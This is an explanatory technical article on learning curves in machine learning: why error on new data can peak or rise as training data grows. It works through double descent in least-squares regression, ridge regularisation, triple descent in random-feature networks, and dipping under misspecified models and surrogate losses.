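# When more training data breaks a simple learned model, and what the breaking point shows about what it learned

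## What it means for a model to break as data grows

A machine-learning model is a mathematical rule that turns an input, such as the floor area of a house, into an output, such as its price. The adjustable numbers in the rule are called parameters. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, while large language models have billions. The training set is a collection of example inputs, each paired with its correct answer. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer on each example, often as the square of the difference. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss across the training set as small as it can.

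That average is the training error. People who build models mostly care about the error on new data, which is the average loss over fresh examples from the same source. The two errors can differ greatly. *Overfitting*, a section of the online textbook Probability for Data Science, gives an example using 20 points from a fourth-order polynomial with a little noise added (standard deviation 0.1). Fitting a fourth-order polynomial to these points leaves a training error of 0.0063. Fitting a fiftieth-order polynomial reduces it to about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, but the curve swings so wildly between the points that its predictions there are worthless. A model that fits its training examples closely but fits other examples poorly is said to overfit.

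### The learning curve

Any single training set can be lucky or unlucky, so a fair account of how error depends on the amount of data has to average over luck. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, do it as follows. Take a training procedure A and a source of examples P. Draw a training set Sₙ of n independent examples from P, train on it, and write R(A(Sₙ)) for the resulting model's error on new data. Then average over all the training sets of size n that P could have produced:

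R̄(n) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ]

The plot of R̄(n) against n is the learning curve. (Many people also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time on one fixed dataset, which Viering and Loog call a training curve.) Nobody has access to P, so researchers estimate the curve by holding back some examples for testing, training on random subsets of each size, and averaging over many repeats. More data can hurt trivially when an added example happens to be highly atypical, but averaging removes this effect, so if R̄(n) still rises, the cause is something other than bad luck.

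Most people expect a model's error only to fall as training data grows, because each example carries some information about the source and the noise in individual examples should average out. In *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, Loog and Viering (2022) collected textbooks and papers that state or assume this, and quoted a reviewer who called the idea "folk wisdom" when summarising their earlier work. It is a decent rule of thumb, but in *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found significant misbehaviour in about 14% of the curves in a database covering 265 tabular datasets, almost twice earlier estimates. That figure includes curves that drop too suddenly as well as curves that rise, so it overstates how often more data hurt. It does supersede the conclusion drawn from the database's 2022 predecessor, that the large majority of curves behave well.

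Researchers have reported many shapes, and four of them recur:

- Steady fall: every increase in n lowers the error, usually by less each time.
- Peak and recovery: error falls, climbs to a maximum, then falls again. When the peak sits near the interpolation threshold, the training-set size up to which a model can still fit every training example exactly, the usual name is double descent.
- Dipping: error falls at first, then rises with more data and never recovers, which requires among other things a misspecified model, a model family that contains no exact description of the process that made the data.
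- Sudden switch: error improves abruptly over a narrow range of sizes.

### Three events under one word

A model can "break" in three ways as its training set grows. Beyond some size, it may no longer reproduce every training example. Its error on new data may rise. Or networks trained on larger sets may compute their answers by a different method from networks trained on smaller ones. The breaking point is the training-set size at which one of these happens, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which one.

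The three kinds of break also require different measurements. Training error is enough to detect a failure of exact fit, but detecting a rise in error on new data requires held-out examples. A change of internal solution may not change either error, and then the only way to find it is to look inside the network.

### The simplest case, worked through

Least-squares regression is simple enough that we can work out exactly when the fit fails and whether the failure matters. Suppose each answer y is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The model has d parameters, one weight per input, and least squares picks the weights that minimise the total squared error on the training set.

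With n ≤ d examples, the model has at least as many unknown weights as equations. Unless some examples are redundant, some choice of weights matches every answer exactly, including the noise. For example, a straight line (d = 2) passes through any two points with different horizontal positions, but a third point with its own noise almost never falls on that line. The interpolation threshold is therefore d.

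To see what happens beyond it, stack the n answers into a vector y = Xβ + ε, where the rows of X are the inputs, β holds the true weights and ε the noise. The fitted values are Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. This matrix projects any vector onto the d-dimensional space of patterns that the model can produce. The true pattern Xβ already lies in that space, so the projection leaves it alone, and what remains after fitting is (I − H)ε, the part of the noise that the model could not absorb. Noise spreads evenly over n directions, with an average squared size of σ² in each. The fit soaks up d of them and leaves n − d. Dividing by n gives the expected training error:

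σ²(n − d)/n = σ²(1 − d/n)

We can check the formula against the polynomial example. A fourth-order polynomial has five coefficients and the noise variance was 0.01, so with 20 points the formula gives 0.01 × (1 − 5/20) = 0.0075. The textbook's single draw gave 0.0063, which is about as close as we'd expect from one draw.

At n = d the expected training error is zero, and from there it climbs towards σ². Somebody watching only this number would see a model getting steadily worse. Yet over the same range the error on new data goes down. Probability for Data Science derives the error for fresh noise at the same inputs, which is σ²(1 + d/n). The learning curve proper needs fresh inputs too, and for normally distributed inputs Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)), which holds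 once n exceeds d + 1. With d = 10, and all errors as multiples of σ²:

| Examples n | Training error | Fresh noise, same inputs | Fresh inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 11.00 |
| 15 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 3.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.11 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

No predictor can get its error below σ² on new data, because the noise in a fresh answer is unpredictable. A training error below σ² is therefore a sign that the weights have partly copied the noise in the training answers. As the data grows, they copy less of it and the training error rises towards σ², which is not a fault in the model. The 11.00 in the top row is on the near side of a peak in the learning curve around n = d. In early research on learning curves, published in 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how many repetitions a person needs to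 memorise lists of meaningless syllables and found that longer lists are harder. Viering and Loog point out that training error usually rises with more data in the same way.

If the noise in this example is zero, the formula gives a training error of zero at every n, so the model has no breaking point of this type even though it still has d parameters. When there is noise, a polynomial with five coefficients and a weighted sum of five unrelated inputs both lose their exact fit after the fifth example. In both cases, the breaking point matches the number of parameters but doesn't show what they compute.

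An exact fit isn't a bad sign in itself, either. Patil and colleagues note that some models with far more parameters than examples fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well.

### Error can rise with nothing full

More training data can raise error on new data even when a model has a single parameter and can describe its subject perfectly. In an example that Loog and Viering take from Grünwald and Kotłowski, someone estimates the chance that a coin lands heads, starting from the assumption that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Before any flips the estimate is one half, which is exactly right if the coin is fair. After one flip, Bayes' rule moves the estimate to ⅔ or ⅓. Under the logarithmic loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome), the expected error on the next flip rises from 0.693 to 0.752. It rises because the starting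 assumption happened to give the right answer, so the first flip could only move the estimate away from it. Further flips eventually bring the error back down.

### Storing examples and storing patterns

To describe the internal kind of break, we need two terms. A memorising solution is a set of internal workings that stores individual training examples and fails on new ones. A generalising solution captures a pattern, so it also works on new examples. Both can fit the training set perfectly, so training error does not distinguish them.

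A model's capacity is the most information about its training data that it can store under a given training procedure, usually measured in bits. If the answers in the data are yes or no and follow no pattern, each takes one bit to store, so a model with a capacity of 1,000 bits cannot reproduce many more than 1,000 of them. If a short rule generates the answers, the model only has to store the rule and may still fit the data exactly, however much there is, as noiseless least squares did.

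In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use weight decay, a training penalty that pushes a network's weights towards zero, to explain why the network's internal solution should depend on dataset size. (Grokking is when a network first fits its training set without generalising, then generalises after much more training.) A memorising solution has to accommodate nearly every added example, so it needs larger and larger weights to give equally confident answers. A generalising solution already gets the new examples right, so its weights don't need to grow. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the generalising solution starts to need smaller weights than the memorising one the critical dataset size. Well above it, a network that has trained for long enough relies mainly on the generalising solution. The memorising solution has collapsed,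 but this break is only internal, because the network still fits its training set as well as before and does better on new data.

In another small network, the same sort of change does come with a rise in error. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its internal activity. In superposition, a network stores more items than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained toy networks to squeeze inputs with 10,000 features through two internal dimensions and then reconstruct them. After training on few examples, the network represented the examples themselves as the corners of a regular polygon. After training on many, it represented five of the features as the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. With amounts of data in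 between, the arrangement was messy and the error on new data had a bump.

### What one number might say about a mechanism

The question is how much of a model's complicated mechanism we can recover from its breaking point, which is a single number.

Smooth learning curves seem to be poor evidence of what a model has learned. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, shows that three different causes produce power-law curves of the same shape: a mixture of learners with different speeds, a world with a long tail of rare situations, and an error made up of components that training removes at very different rates. Novikov concludes that the learner's internal structure can't be judged from the curve. An error curve that never rises is no better as evidence of good internals. Loog and Viering describe a procedure called "memorize", whose curve provably never rises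 even though it only stores the most frequent label for each object it has seen and learns nothing about any other object.

A break might be more informative than a smooth curve, because it has a location, and one can compare a location with something countable: parameters, bits, or the number of times each feature turns up in the data. In noisy least squares the comparison works perfectly. A break might also rule some learners out. In Novikov's own model, a learner that never forgets and whose surroundings stay constant cannot get worse, so a rise in error would point to forgetting or to a changed environment. That inference does not travel well, though. The coin estimate got worse in constant surroundings, and it forgot nothing, unless moving off a lucky first guess counts as forgetting. (Novikov allows that other models could have other explanations.)

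A more practical worry is whether the transitions occur at the same dataset sizes when the experiment is repeated. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the toy experiment of Henighan and colleagues, following their description as closely as he could. He found the same three regimes and the same kinds of arrangement inside the network. But the feature regime began at about 20,000 training examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and the messy middle regime began at about 100, compared with 700. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could find the cause. The original team suspected an unnoticed difference in training settings, and replied that for a toy problem they cared that the transition existed and not much about exactly where it occurred.

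## Theory: why error peaks when examples match parameters

Nobody could explain exactly why the toy networks' transitions occurred where they did. For linear regression, a page of algebra is enough to derive the average error at almost every training-set size, and the error peaks when the number of examples, n, equals the number of parameters, d.

We return to the noisy least-squares example, with each of the d inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. Statisticians call such inputs isotropic because they vary equally in every direction. This time we start with n < d, where infinitely many sets of weights fit the training examples exactly, so the learning curve depends on which set training produces. Most of the theory assumes the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent, which trains a model in many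 small steps that reduce the training error, reaches this solution if the weights start at zero. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction at right angles to all of those inputs.

### Deriving the curve

Let β be the true weights, β̂ the learned weights, and |β|² the sum of the squared weights. With isotropic inputs, the error on new data is σ² + |β − β̂|², where the second term is the excess error. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) derived the exact average of the excess error in *Two models of double descent for weak features*.

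As before, the rows of X are the training inputs and y = Xβ + ε. For n < d the minimum-norm solution is β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Substituting for y gives

β − β̂ = (I − Π)β − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

where Π = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X projects onto the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. The vector (I − Π)β lies at right angles to that space and Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε lies inside it. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up to the excess error, and we can average each separately.

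The training set contains no information about the part of the true weights given by (I − Π)β. The training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, which captures n/d of |β|² on average, so the missed signal averages |β|²(1 − n/d).

The rest is noise that the weights have absorbed. Its average squared length is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Entry i is the reciprocal of the squared distance from example i to the space spanned by the other n − 1 examples. That space takes up n − 1 of the d dimensions, so the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and its reciprocal averages 1/(d − n − 1). Summing over the n entries gives the absorbed noise an average squared length of σ²n/(d − n − 1).

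Once n exceeds d, the training inputs span the whole space and no signal is missing. The same calculation, with rows and columns swapped, gives the noise that remains:

Excess error = |β|²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1), for n < d − 1

Excess error = σ²d/(n − d − 1), for n > d + 1

At n = d − 1, d and d + 1, the error averaged over training sets is infinite. Any single training run still has a finite error, but rare training sets produce errors so large that the average diverges.

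Below the threshold, each new example reveals one more direction of the true weights, which cuts the missed signal by |β|²/d. It also adds another noisy answer that the weights must match exactly, and leaves one fewer spare direction for doing so.

### One case in numbers

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, took d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and |β| = 1, and found that the average of 50 simulated trials closely followed the theory. The exact formulas, together with the training-error formula σ²(1 − d/n), give:

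| Examples n | Missed signal | Absorbed noise | Excess error | Training error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1, so with 990 examples the regression does worse than a model that has learned nothing. It needs about 1,054 examples to do better than it did with 900.

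The model stops fitting its training set exactly just after 1,000 examples, but its error on new data starts to rise about a hundred examples earlier. The rise begins where the slope of the first formula is zero, at d − n − 1 ≈ dσ/|β|, which is n ≈ 899 here. Halving σ moves this point to about 949, and if σ is as large as |β|, the error rises from the first example. The peak stays at 1,000 in every case. At least for inputs like these, the peak is therefore a better guide to the parameter count than the point where error starts to rise, which depends heavily on the noise.

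### Dividing by almost nothing

A model with two weights shows where the absorbed noise comes from. Suppose both true weights are zero, so every answer is pure noise. The first training input is (1, 0), with the answer 0.1. The minimum-norm weights are (0.1, 0), which do little harm. The second input is (1, 0.1), with the answer −0.1. The second coordinate has risen by 0.1 and the answer has fallen by 0.2, so the second weight must be −2 to fit both examples. Noise of size 0.1 has produced a weight twenty times as large. If a third input, (0, 1), is added with the answer 0, an exact fit is no longer possible, and least squares brings the second weight back to about −0.01.

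The trouble in the middle step is that the two inputs are almost parallel, so the sample barely varies along the second direction. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, wrote out the general version. For a new input x, the part of the prediction error that comes from absorbed noise is

Σᵣ (1/sᵣ) (x · vᵣ) (uᵣ · e)

Here each vᵣ is a direction in the space of inputs, and sᵣ, a singular value of X, measures how much the training inputs vary along it. The vector uᵣ is the matching pattern across the training examples, and e lists the residuals, the errors on the training answers that even the best possible weights would leave. A term in this sum becomes huge only when the training inputs barely vary along vᵣ, the residuals have a sizeable component along uᵣ, and the new input varies along vᵣ.

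Small singular values are most likely near n = d. When there are few examples in a space of many dimensions, each new input points mostly in a direction the others don't share. The squared length of this unshared part is about d − n. With d = 1000, that is 500 at n = 500 but only 10 at n = 990, so the last examples before the threshold each add a direction in which the data vary very little. Examples after the threshold can only add variation to existing directions. A direction with no variation adds no error from noise, because the minimum-norm solution puts no weight on it. Nakkiran showed that below the threshold an added example always increases the noise term, whatever its input, so this part of the rise doesn't depend on an unlucky draw. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) similarly ties the excess error of gradient descent to the smallest positive eigenvalue of the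 feature covariance, which is the square of the smallest non-zero singular value, up to scaling.

Schaeffer and colleagues then removed the conditions one at a time, on synthetic data and on three real datasets (California house prices, diabetes progression and national life expectancy). In one version they discarded all singular values below a cutoff. In another they stopped the test inputs from varying along the weakest directions of the training inputs. In the last they replaced every answer with the prediction of a linear model fitted to the whole dataset, so that the best linear model left no residuals. Each change removed the peak on all four datasets. Because these experiments intervene on the supposed cause, they are better evidence for the mechanism than a matching curve would be.

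In an example with 512 input variables, *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the peak appears only at new inputs. The error at the training inputs falls steadily as the number of training examples, n, grows, while the error at new inputs peaks at n = 512.

The residuals don't have to be random. If a model leaves out some relevant inputs, Belkin and colleagues' formula adds the squares of the omitted weights to σ². A source with no noise, but with omitted weights whose squares total 0.01, would produce exactly Nakkiran's curve. Schaeffer and colleagues use this point to explain the error bump in Henighan and colleagues' toy networks, whose answers also had no noise. The networks' narrow middle layer leaves errors that no setting of the weights can remove.

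### The same number of weights without a peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ|β̂|² to the total squared error on the training set, which is weight decay for a linear model. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that with isotropic normal inputs and the best λ, an extra example never raises the average error on new data. Their theorem holds for every n, d, σ and β, whereas most earlier results assumed that n and d both go to infinity. For any number of examples, the best λ is dσ²/|β|², which is 10 in the case above.

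The proof explains why the penalty works. With the best λ, the average excess error is the average of

σ² Σᵢ 1/(sᵢ² + λ)

where the sum runs over all d directions and sᵢ = 0 for those that the training inputs don't reach. Adding an example to X can raise its singular values, in order of size, but cannot lower any of them. Every term in the sum therefore shrinks or stays the same. Without the penalty, a newly reached direction goes from adding no noise to adding σ²/s² with s close to zero. With the penalty, the direction contributes σ²/λ from the beginning, and this can only come down. Using a standard approximation for large d, the excess errors in the table become 0.51, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01.

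The best penalty λ depends on σ and |β|, which nobody knows in practice, so people tune it on held-out data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) shows that with a fixed penalty the error may still rise and fall. Outside the isotropic normal case, more data can raise the error even with the best penalty, as Nakkiran and colleagues showed with a small counterexample. With probability 0.98 the input is (1, 0) and the answer is 1. Otherwise the input is (0, 1) and the answer is 20 or −20 at random. The clean first input works best with almost no penalty and the noisy second one with a very large penalty, but λ has to be the same for both. Going from one training example to two raises the average error from below 8.157 to above 8.179, with the best λ for each sample size. This tiny rise rules out a general theorem that more data never increases the error when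 the penalty is chosen optimally.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that well-tuned ridge regression never gets worse with more data when the inputs are normally distributed and vary more in some directions than in others. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) proved a version of this conjecture for the limit in which the number of input variables and the number of examples grow in proportion.

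Researchers knew about the peak, and ways to avoid it, decades before it was called "double descent". Leo Breiman and David Freedman published the formula for n ≥ d in 1983, including the infinite values at n = d and n = d + 1. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the first full observation of the peak to experiments that Vallet and colleagues published in 1989. Vallet's group trained minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data, saw the learning curve fall, peak and fall again, and showed that regularisation helps. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings and in the limit of many inputs, that the error falls as soon as n/d moves away from 1 in either direction. The name dates from 2019, when Belkin and others plotted the error of several kinds of model against the number of parameters.

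Loog and colleagues also point to a learner whose error doesn't peak, the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It has as many weights as the minimum-norm classifier, but in early experiments its error fell steadily, and theory from the 1990s gives the same result for a closely related learner. So a model can have d weights and still show no peak at n = d, perhaps because its training procedure never encounters small singular values.

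### What the peak counts

When there is a peak, we can infer from its location how many independent directions the training procedure has to fit. With isotropic inputs and plain linear regression, that number equals the number of weights. We can't infer the weights themselves from the location, because the formulas depend on β only through its length. Two sources with different weights produce the same learning curve if |β| and σ match.

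When inputs have unequal variances, error can also peak at fewer examples than the model has parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues ran an unpenalised regression on 30 inputs, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1. The true weights lay almost entirely on the low-variance inputs. The learning curve had two peaks, one around n = 15 and one at n = 30, the number of weights. Around 15 examples, the regression had just enough data to fit the weights on the high-variance inputs, and the signal from the low-variance inputs acted as noise in that fit. The first peak therefore depends on the split in input variance, and someone who saw only that part of the curve would conclude that the model had half its actual size.

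In a neural network, the number of inputs and the number of parameters are different quantities, and d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, found that error can peak when the number of training examples, n, matches either one. They analysed a two-layer network in which D inputs pass through fixed random weights and a nonlinear function to produce P features, and training sets only the P weights on those features. With heavy noise in the answers, the error peaked at n = D and again at n = P.

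In their explanation, when there are many inputs, the nonlinear function's output behaves like a linear function of the inputs plus an independent random part. The linear part can vary in only D directions, so its singular values are smallest at n = D, while the random part varies in all P directions, so its singular values are smallest at n = P. At n = D, the random part keeps the singular values of the whole away from zero, much as a ridge penalty would. This softens the peak there, so it is visible only when the noise is strong and the function is close to linear. If the function is exactly linear, the only peak is at n = D, even with ten times as many trained weights as inputs.

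The two peaks also have different causes. The peak at n = D comes entirely from noise in the answers, while the peak at n = P also comes partly from the random initial weights, so it remains even in noiseless data. D'Ascoli and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small three-layer networks on artificial data. Weight decay, or averaging the predictions of ten networks, flattened the peak at the parameter count much more than the peak at the input dimension. If a well-regularised network still has a peak, it may therefore reflect the dimension of the data more than the size of the network.

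On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the results were less tidy. Error was high across a broad region below n = D. The other peak moved to larger n during training, and the n at which it occurred grew more slowly than P. These networks were small even by the standards of 2020, so they help explain the mechanism but are weak evidence about current large models.

The peak can occur away from the interpolation threshold. In *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, Li and Sonthalia (2024) prove for two simple cases that a peak occurs where there are more training examples than parameters, a region in which earlier theory had found only ordinary behaviour. They argue that the peak's location depends on both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of the sample covariance.

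Other recent theory has mostly shown that the classic peak occurs in more settings. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) gives exact error formulas for noisy data with sine-wave features, extending a noiseless analysis by Belkin and colleagues. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) places the peak at one feature per example for linear regression on Gaussian features, then extends the result and applies it to quantum extreme learning. In that method, a fixed quantum system computes the features, and training sets only the final linear weights. The peak also seems to persist when data contain missing values and outliers, according to a 2025 result by Park and Lee cited in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026). But the textbook-length *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against generalizing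 too much from the solvable case, which covers only isotropic inputs and one particular way of choosing the weights.

### An objection to counting parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the raw number of parameters was the wrong quantity to plot. They re-ran well-known double descent experiments that hold the data fixed and add parameters. In one of these, the original experimenters grew a single decision tree until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging more and more trees. The error peaked exactly where they switched to averaging. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier.

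Linear regression has a similar hidden switch, which happens when the number of features exceeds the number of examples, n. Curth and colleagues proved that a minimum-norm fit past this point is equivalent to first finding n directions that describe the training inputs, ignoring the answers, and then fitting one weight for each direction by ordinary least squares. Adding more features improves the directions but doesn't increase the number of fitted weights.

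Their experiments vary the number of parameters, but the equivalence holds for any n below d, so it also applies to learning curves. To the left of the peak, each new example adds a fitted direction, so the ratio stays at one example per fitted weight. To the right, the number of fitted weights stays at d as examples are added, so the ratio grows. The rising part of the curve therefore compares larger and larger fitted models, each with just enough examples to fit its weights.

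Curth and colleagues propose replacing the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters. A linear regression's prediction at x is a weighted sum of the training answers, Σᵢ cᵢ(x)yᵢ. The effective number is n, the number of training examples, times the average of Σᵢ cᵢ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs. For ordinary least squares with n > d, where d is the number of weights, the effective number equals d when the chosen inputs are the training inputs. When they are test inputs, it stops rising at the switch, and when Curth and colleagues plotted error against it, the double descent curves folded back into the traditional U shape. They limited the claim to trees, boosting and linear regression, and left open whether it holds for deep networks.

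I think the objection to raw counts is right, but the effective number that replaces them doesn't help much with inferring a mechanism. In Nakkiran's case, the effective number at fresh inputs is n²/(d − n − 1) below the threshold, which gives about 501 at n = 500, 8,182 at n = 900 and 108,900 at n = 990. Multiplying any of these by σ²/n gives the absorbed noise in the table. The effective number matches the peak so well because, in this model, it is the noise term in different units. It measures how strongly predictions react to noise in the training answers rather than counting anything in the model, which has only 1,000 weights, so many different mechanisms could produce the same value.

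## Theory: when the wrong kind of model gets worse for good

Dipping is a permanent rise in error on new data as the training set grows, unlike the temporary peak at n = d, so the learner does best with a limited training set. Marco Loog and Robert Duin described it in 2012. Loog and Viering give two conditions for it: the model is misspecified, and training minimises a different measure from the one used to judge the result.

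The second condition is standard practice in classification. People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, the share of new examples it labels wrongly. Finding the straight boundary with the lowest error rate is computationally intractable in general, so training instead minimises a surrogate loss, such as the squared difference between the model's output and a label written as −1 or +1. Most surrogates are convex, so a linear model's average loss is bowl-shaped, with no false minimum where training could get stuck.

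### A line that does best with five examples

Suppose 50% of examples have input x = 0 and label −1, 40% have x = 1 and label +1, and 10% have x = 100 and label +1. The learner fits a least-squares line to the labels and predicts +1 wherever the line is above zero. The task is easy, because any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies every example correctly. But no straight line passes through all three points, so a linear model of the labels is misspecified.

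If a small sample misses the far cluster but contains both of the others, the fitted line is 2x − 1. It crosses zero at x = 0.5 and classifies all three clusters correctly, including the far one.

The input has mean 10.4 and variance 892.24, the label has mean 0, and their covariance is 10.4. With unlimited data, the line therefore has slope 10.4/892.24 and is about 0.0117x − 0.121. At x = 1 its height is −0.11, so the learner labels that whole cluster −1 and has an error rate of 0.4.

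For samples in between, a simple rule works up to about n = 50. Seen from x = 100, the clusters at 0 and 1 are almost the same place. Once the sample contains a far point, the line passes close to the average label of the near points, and whichever near cluster has more points in the sample decides the prediction for both. If that is the cluster at 0, the error rate is 0.4. If it is the cluster at 1, the error rate is 0.5. If they tie, the line just squeezes between them and makes no mistakes. A sample from a single location gives the same prediction everywhere and an error rate of 0.5. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities gives the learning curve:

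| Examples n | Chance of missing the far cluster | Expected error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.40 |

The learner does best with five examples. (The zigzag is not a rounding error. When the sample contains one far point, the near clusters can tie only if n is odd.)

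The line 2x − 1 has a height of 199 at x = 100, where the label is 1. It classifies that point correctly, but the gap of 198 makes the squared loss there very large. Averaged over all examples, this perfect classifier has a squared loss of about 3,920, while the line that gets 40% of examples wrong has a loss of 0.88. The breakdown shows that the learner was fitting the numbers −1 and +1 all along. The good boundary was a by-product of that fit and depended on the sample leaving out the far cluster.

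We can check this diagnosis by changing the loss. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z), where z is the output multiplied by the label, so it is zero when the output is on the right side of zero by at least 1. The line 2x − 1 then has zero loss, and with enough data a hinge-loss learner using the same straight lines makes no errors. Keeping least squares but adding an x² term to the model also works. A parabola passes through all three labels, so the learner stops making errors once the sample contains all three clusters.

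The error rate can rise while the line still fits its training set exactly. The line stops fitting exactly only when the sample contains all three locations. If the sample has points only at 0 and 100, the line fits them exactly, but its error rate is still 0.4.

### How wrong a classifier can become

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) proved in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that if even the best linear classifier gets a small share ν of examples wrong, minimising a convex loss such as the hinge loss can give an error rate close to 1.

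The construction has four clusters of examples on a line. Nearly all the examples lie close to zero, half of them at x = M with the label +1 and half at x = −M with the label −1. The remaining fraction ν lies at x = 1 with the label −1 and at x = −1 with the label +1. Predicting +1 for positive x and −1 for negative x gets only this fraction wrong.

By symmetry we can leave out the intercept and write the output as wx. For a loss φ(z), the average loss is

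(1 − ν)φ(Mw) + νφ(−w)

and its slope at w = 0 is φ′(0)[(1 − ν)M − ν]. The usual losses fall as the output moves towards the right answer, so φ′(0) is negative. If M is smaller than ν/(1 − ν), the bracket is negative too. The average loss then rises as w increases from zero, so its minimum lies at a negative w, and the learner gets everything wrong except the few contrary points. With ν = 0.01 and M = 0.005, its error rate is 99%. Yet a sample of ten examples has a 90% chance of containing no contrary points, and a learner trained on such a sample nearly always has an error rate of 1%.

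The problem arises because most examples lie very close to the boundary, where classifying them correctly reduces the loss only slightly. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and some linear rule with a weight vector of length at most B puts all but a share ν of the examples on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1. Ben-David and colleagues show that minimising the hinge loss then gives an error rate below (B + 1)ν. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, this bound is 11%. In the construction above, B is 200 and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. No convex loss can improve on the hinge loss's worst case by more than about a factor of two. For the exponential loss, the worst case grows exponentially with B.

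Ben-David and colleagues seem to overstate one result. They write that when some linear classifier makes no errors, minimising any convex loss with a negative slope at zero will also give no errors. The three-cluster example is a counterexample for the squared loss, which penalises outputs for being too far on the correct side. The statement does hold for the hinge loss, and for any such loss if the model family contains the best possible predictor.

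Dipping also occurs in models other than straight lines. Loog and Viering describe a decision-tree program, C4.5, whose error grew with more data when the label depended on whether the number of ones in the input was odd or even. The program builds its tree greedily, one split at a time, so it doesn't directly minimise the error of the whole tree. Yan and colleagues found dipping in real tabular datasets as well. Dips are difficult to predict. In November 2026 Novikov still listed two related questions as open: which minimal assumptions produce curves that rise, and how to extrapolate a curve from its early part.

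### Rising error with the right objective

More training data can raise a learner's expected loss even when the learner is judged by the same loss it minimises. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) studies empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model in a family with the lowest average loss on the training set. The paper proves that, for linear models with the squared, absolute or hinge loss, for any sample size there is a source of data on which one more example raises the expected loss.

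One of their examples has a single parameter. The model is y = wx, with no intercept. Almost every example is (0.1, 1), which needs a slope of 10, but a share q = 0.00001 are (1, 1), which need a slope of 1. A sample with only ordinary points gives w = 10 and a squared error of 81 at the rare point, which adds 81q to the average. With probability of about nq, the sample contains one rare point. Its input is ten times as large, so it pulls the slope well below 10 and creates errors at all the ordinary points. Working out the slope and adding the two costs gives

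Error ≈ 81q + nq × 0.81/(1 + 0.01(n − 1))²

A larger sample is more likely to contain a rare point, but it also reduces that point's influence on the fit. At first the higher chance matters more, so the error climbs from 0.00082 with one example to 0.00101 with 99. It then falls back to about 0.00081. If the ordinary inputs were 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the other point were rare enough, the error would peak at 9,999 examples.

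The model is misspecified, since no single slope fits both points. But this rise isn't dipping, because the learner minimises the loss we judge it by and eventually recovers. It also isn't the peak at n = d, because d is 1 here.

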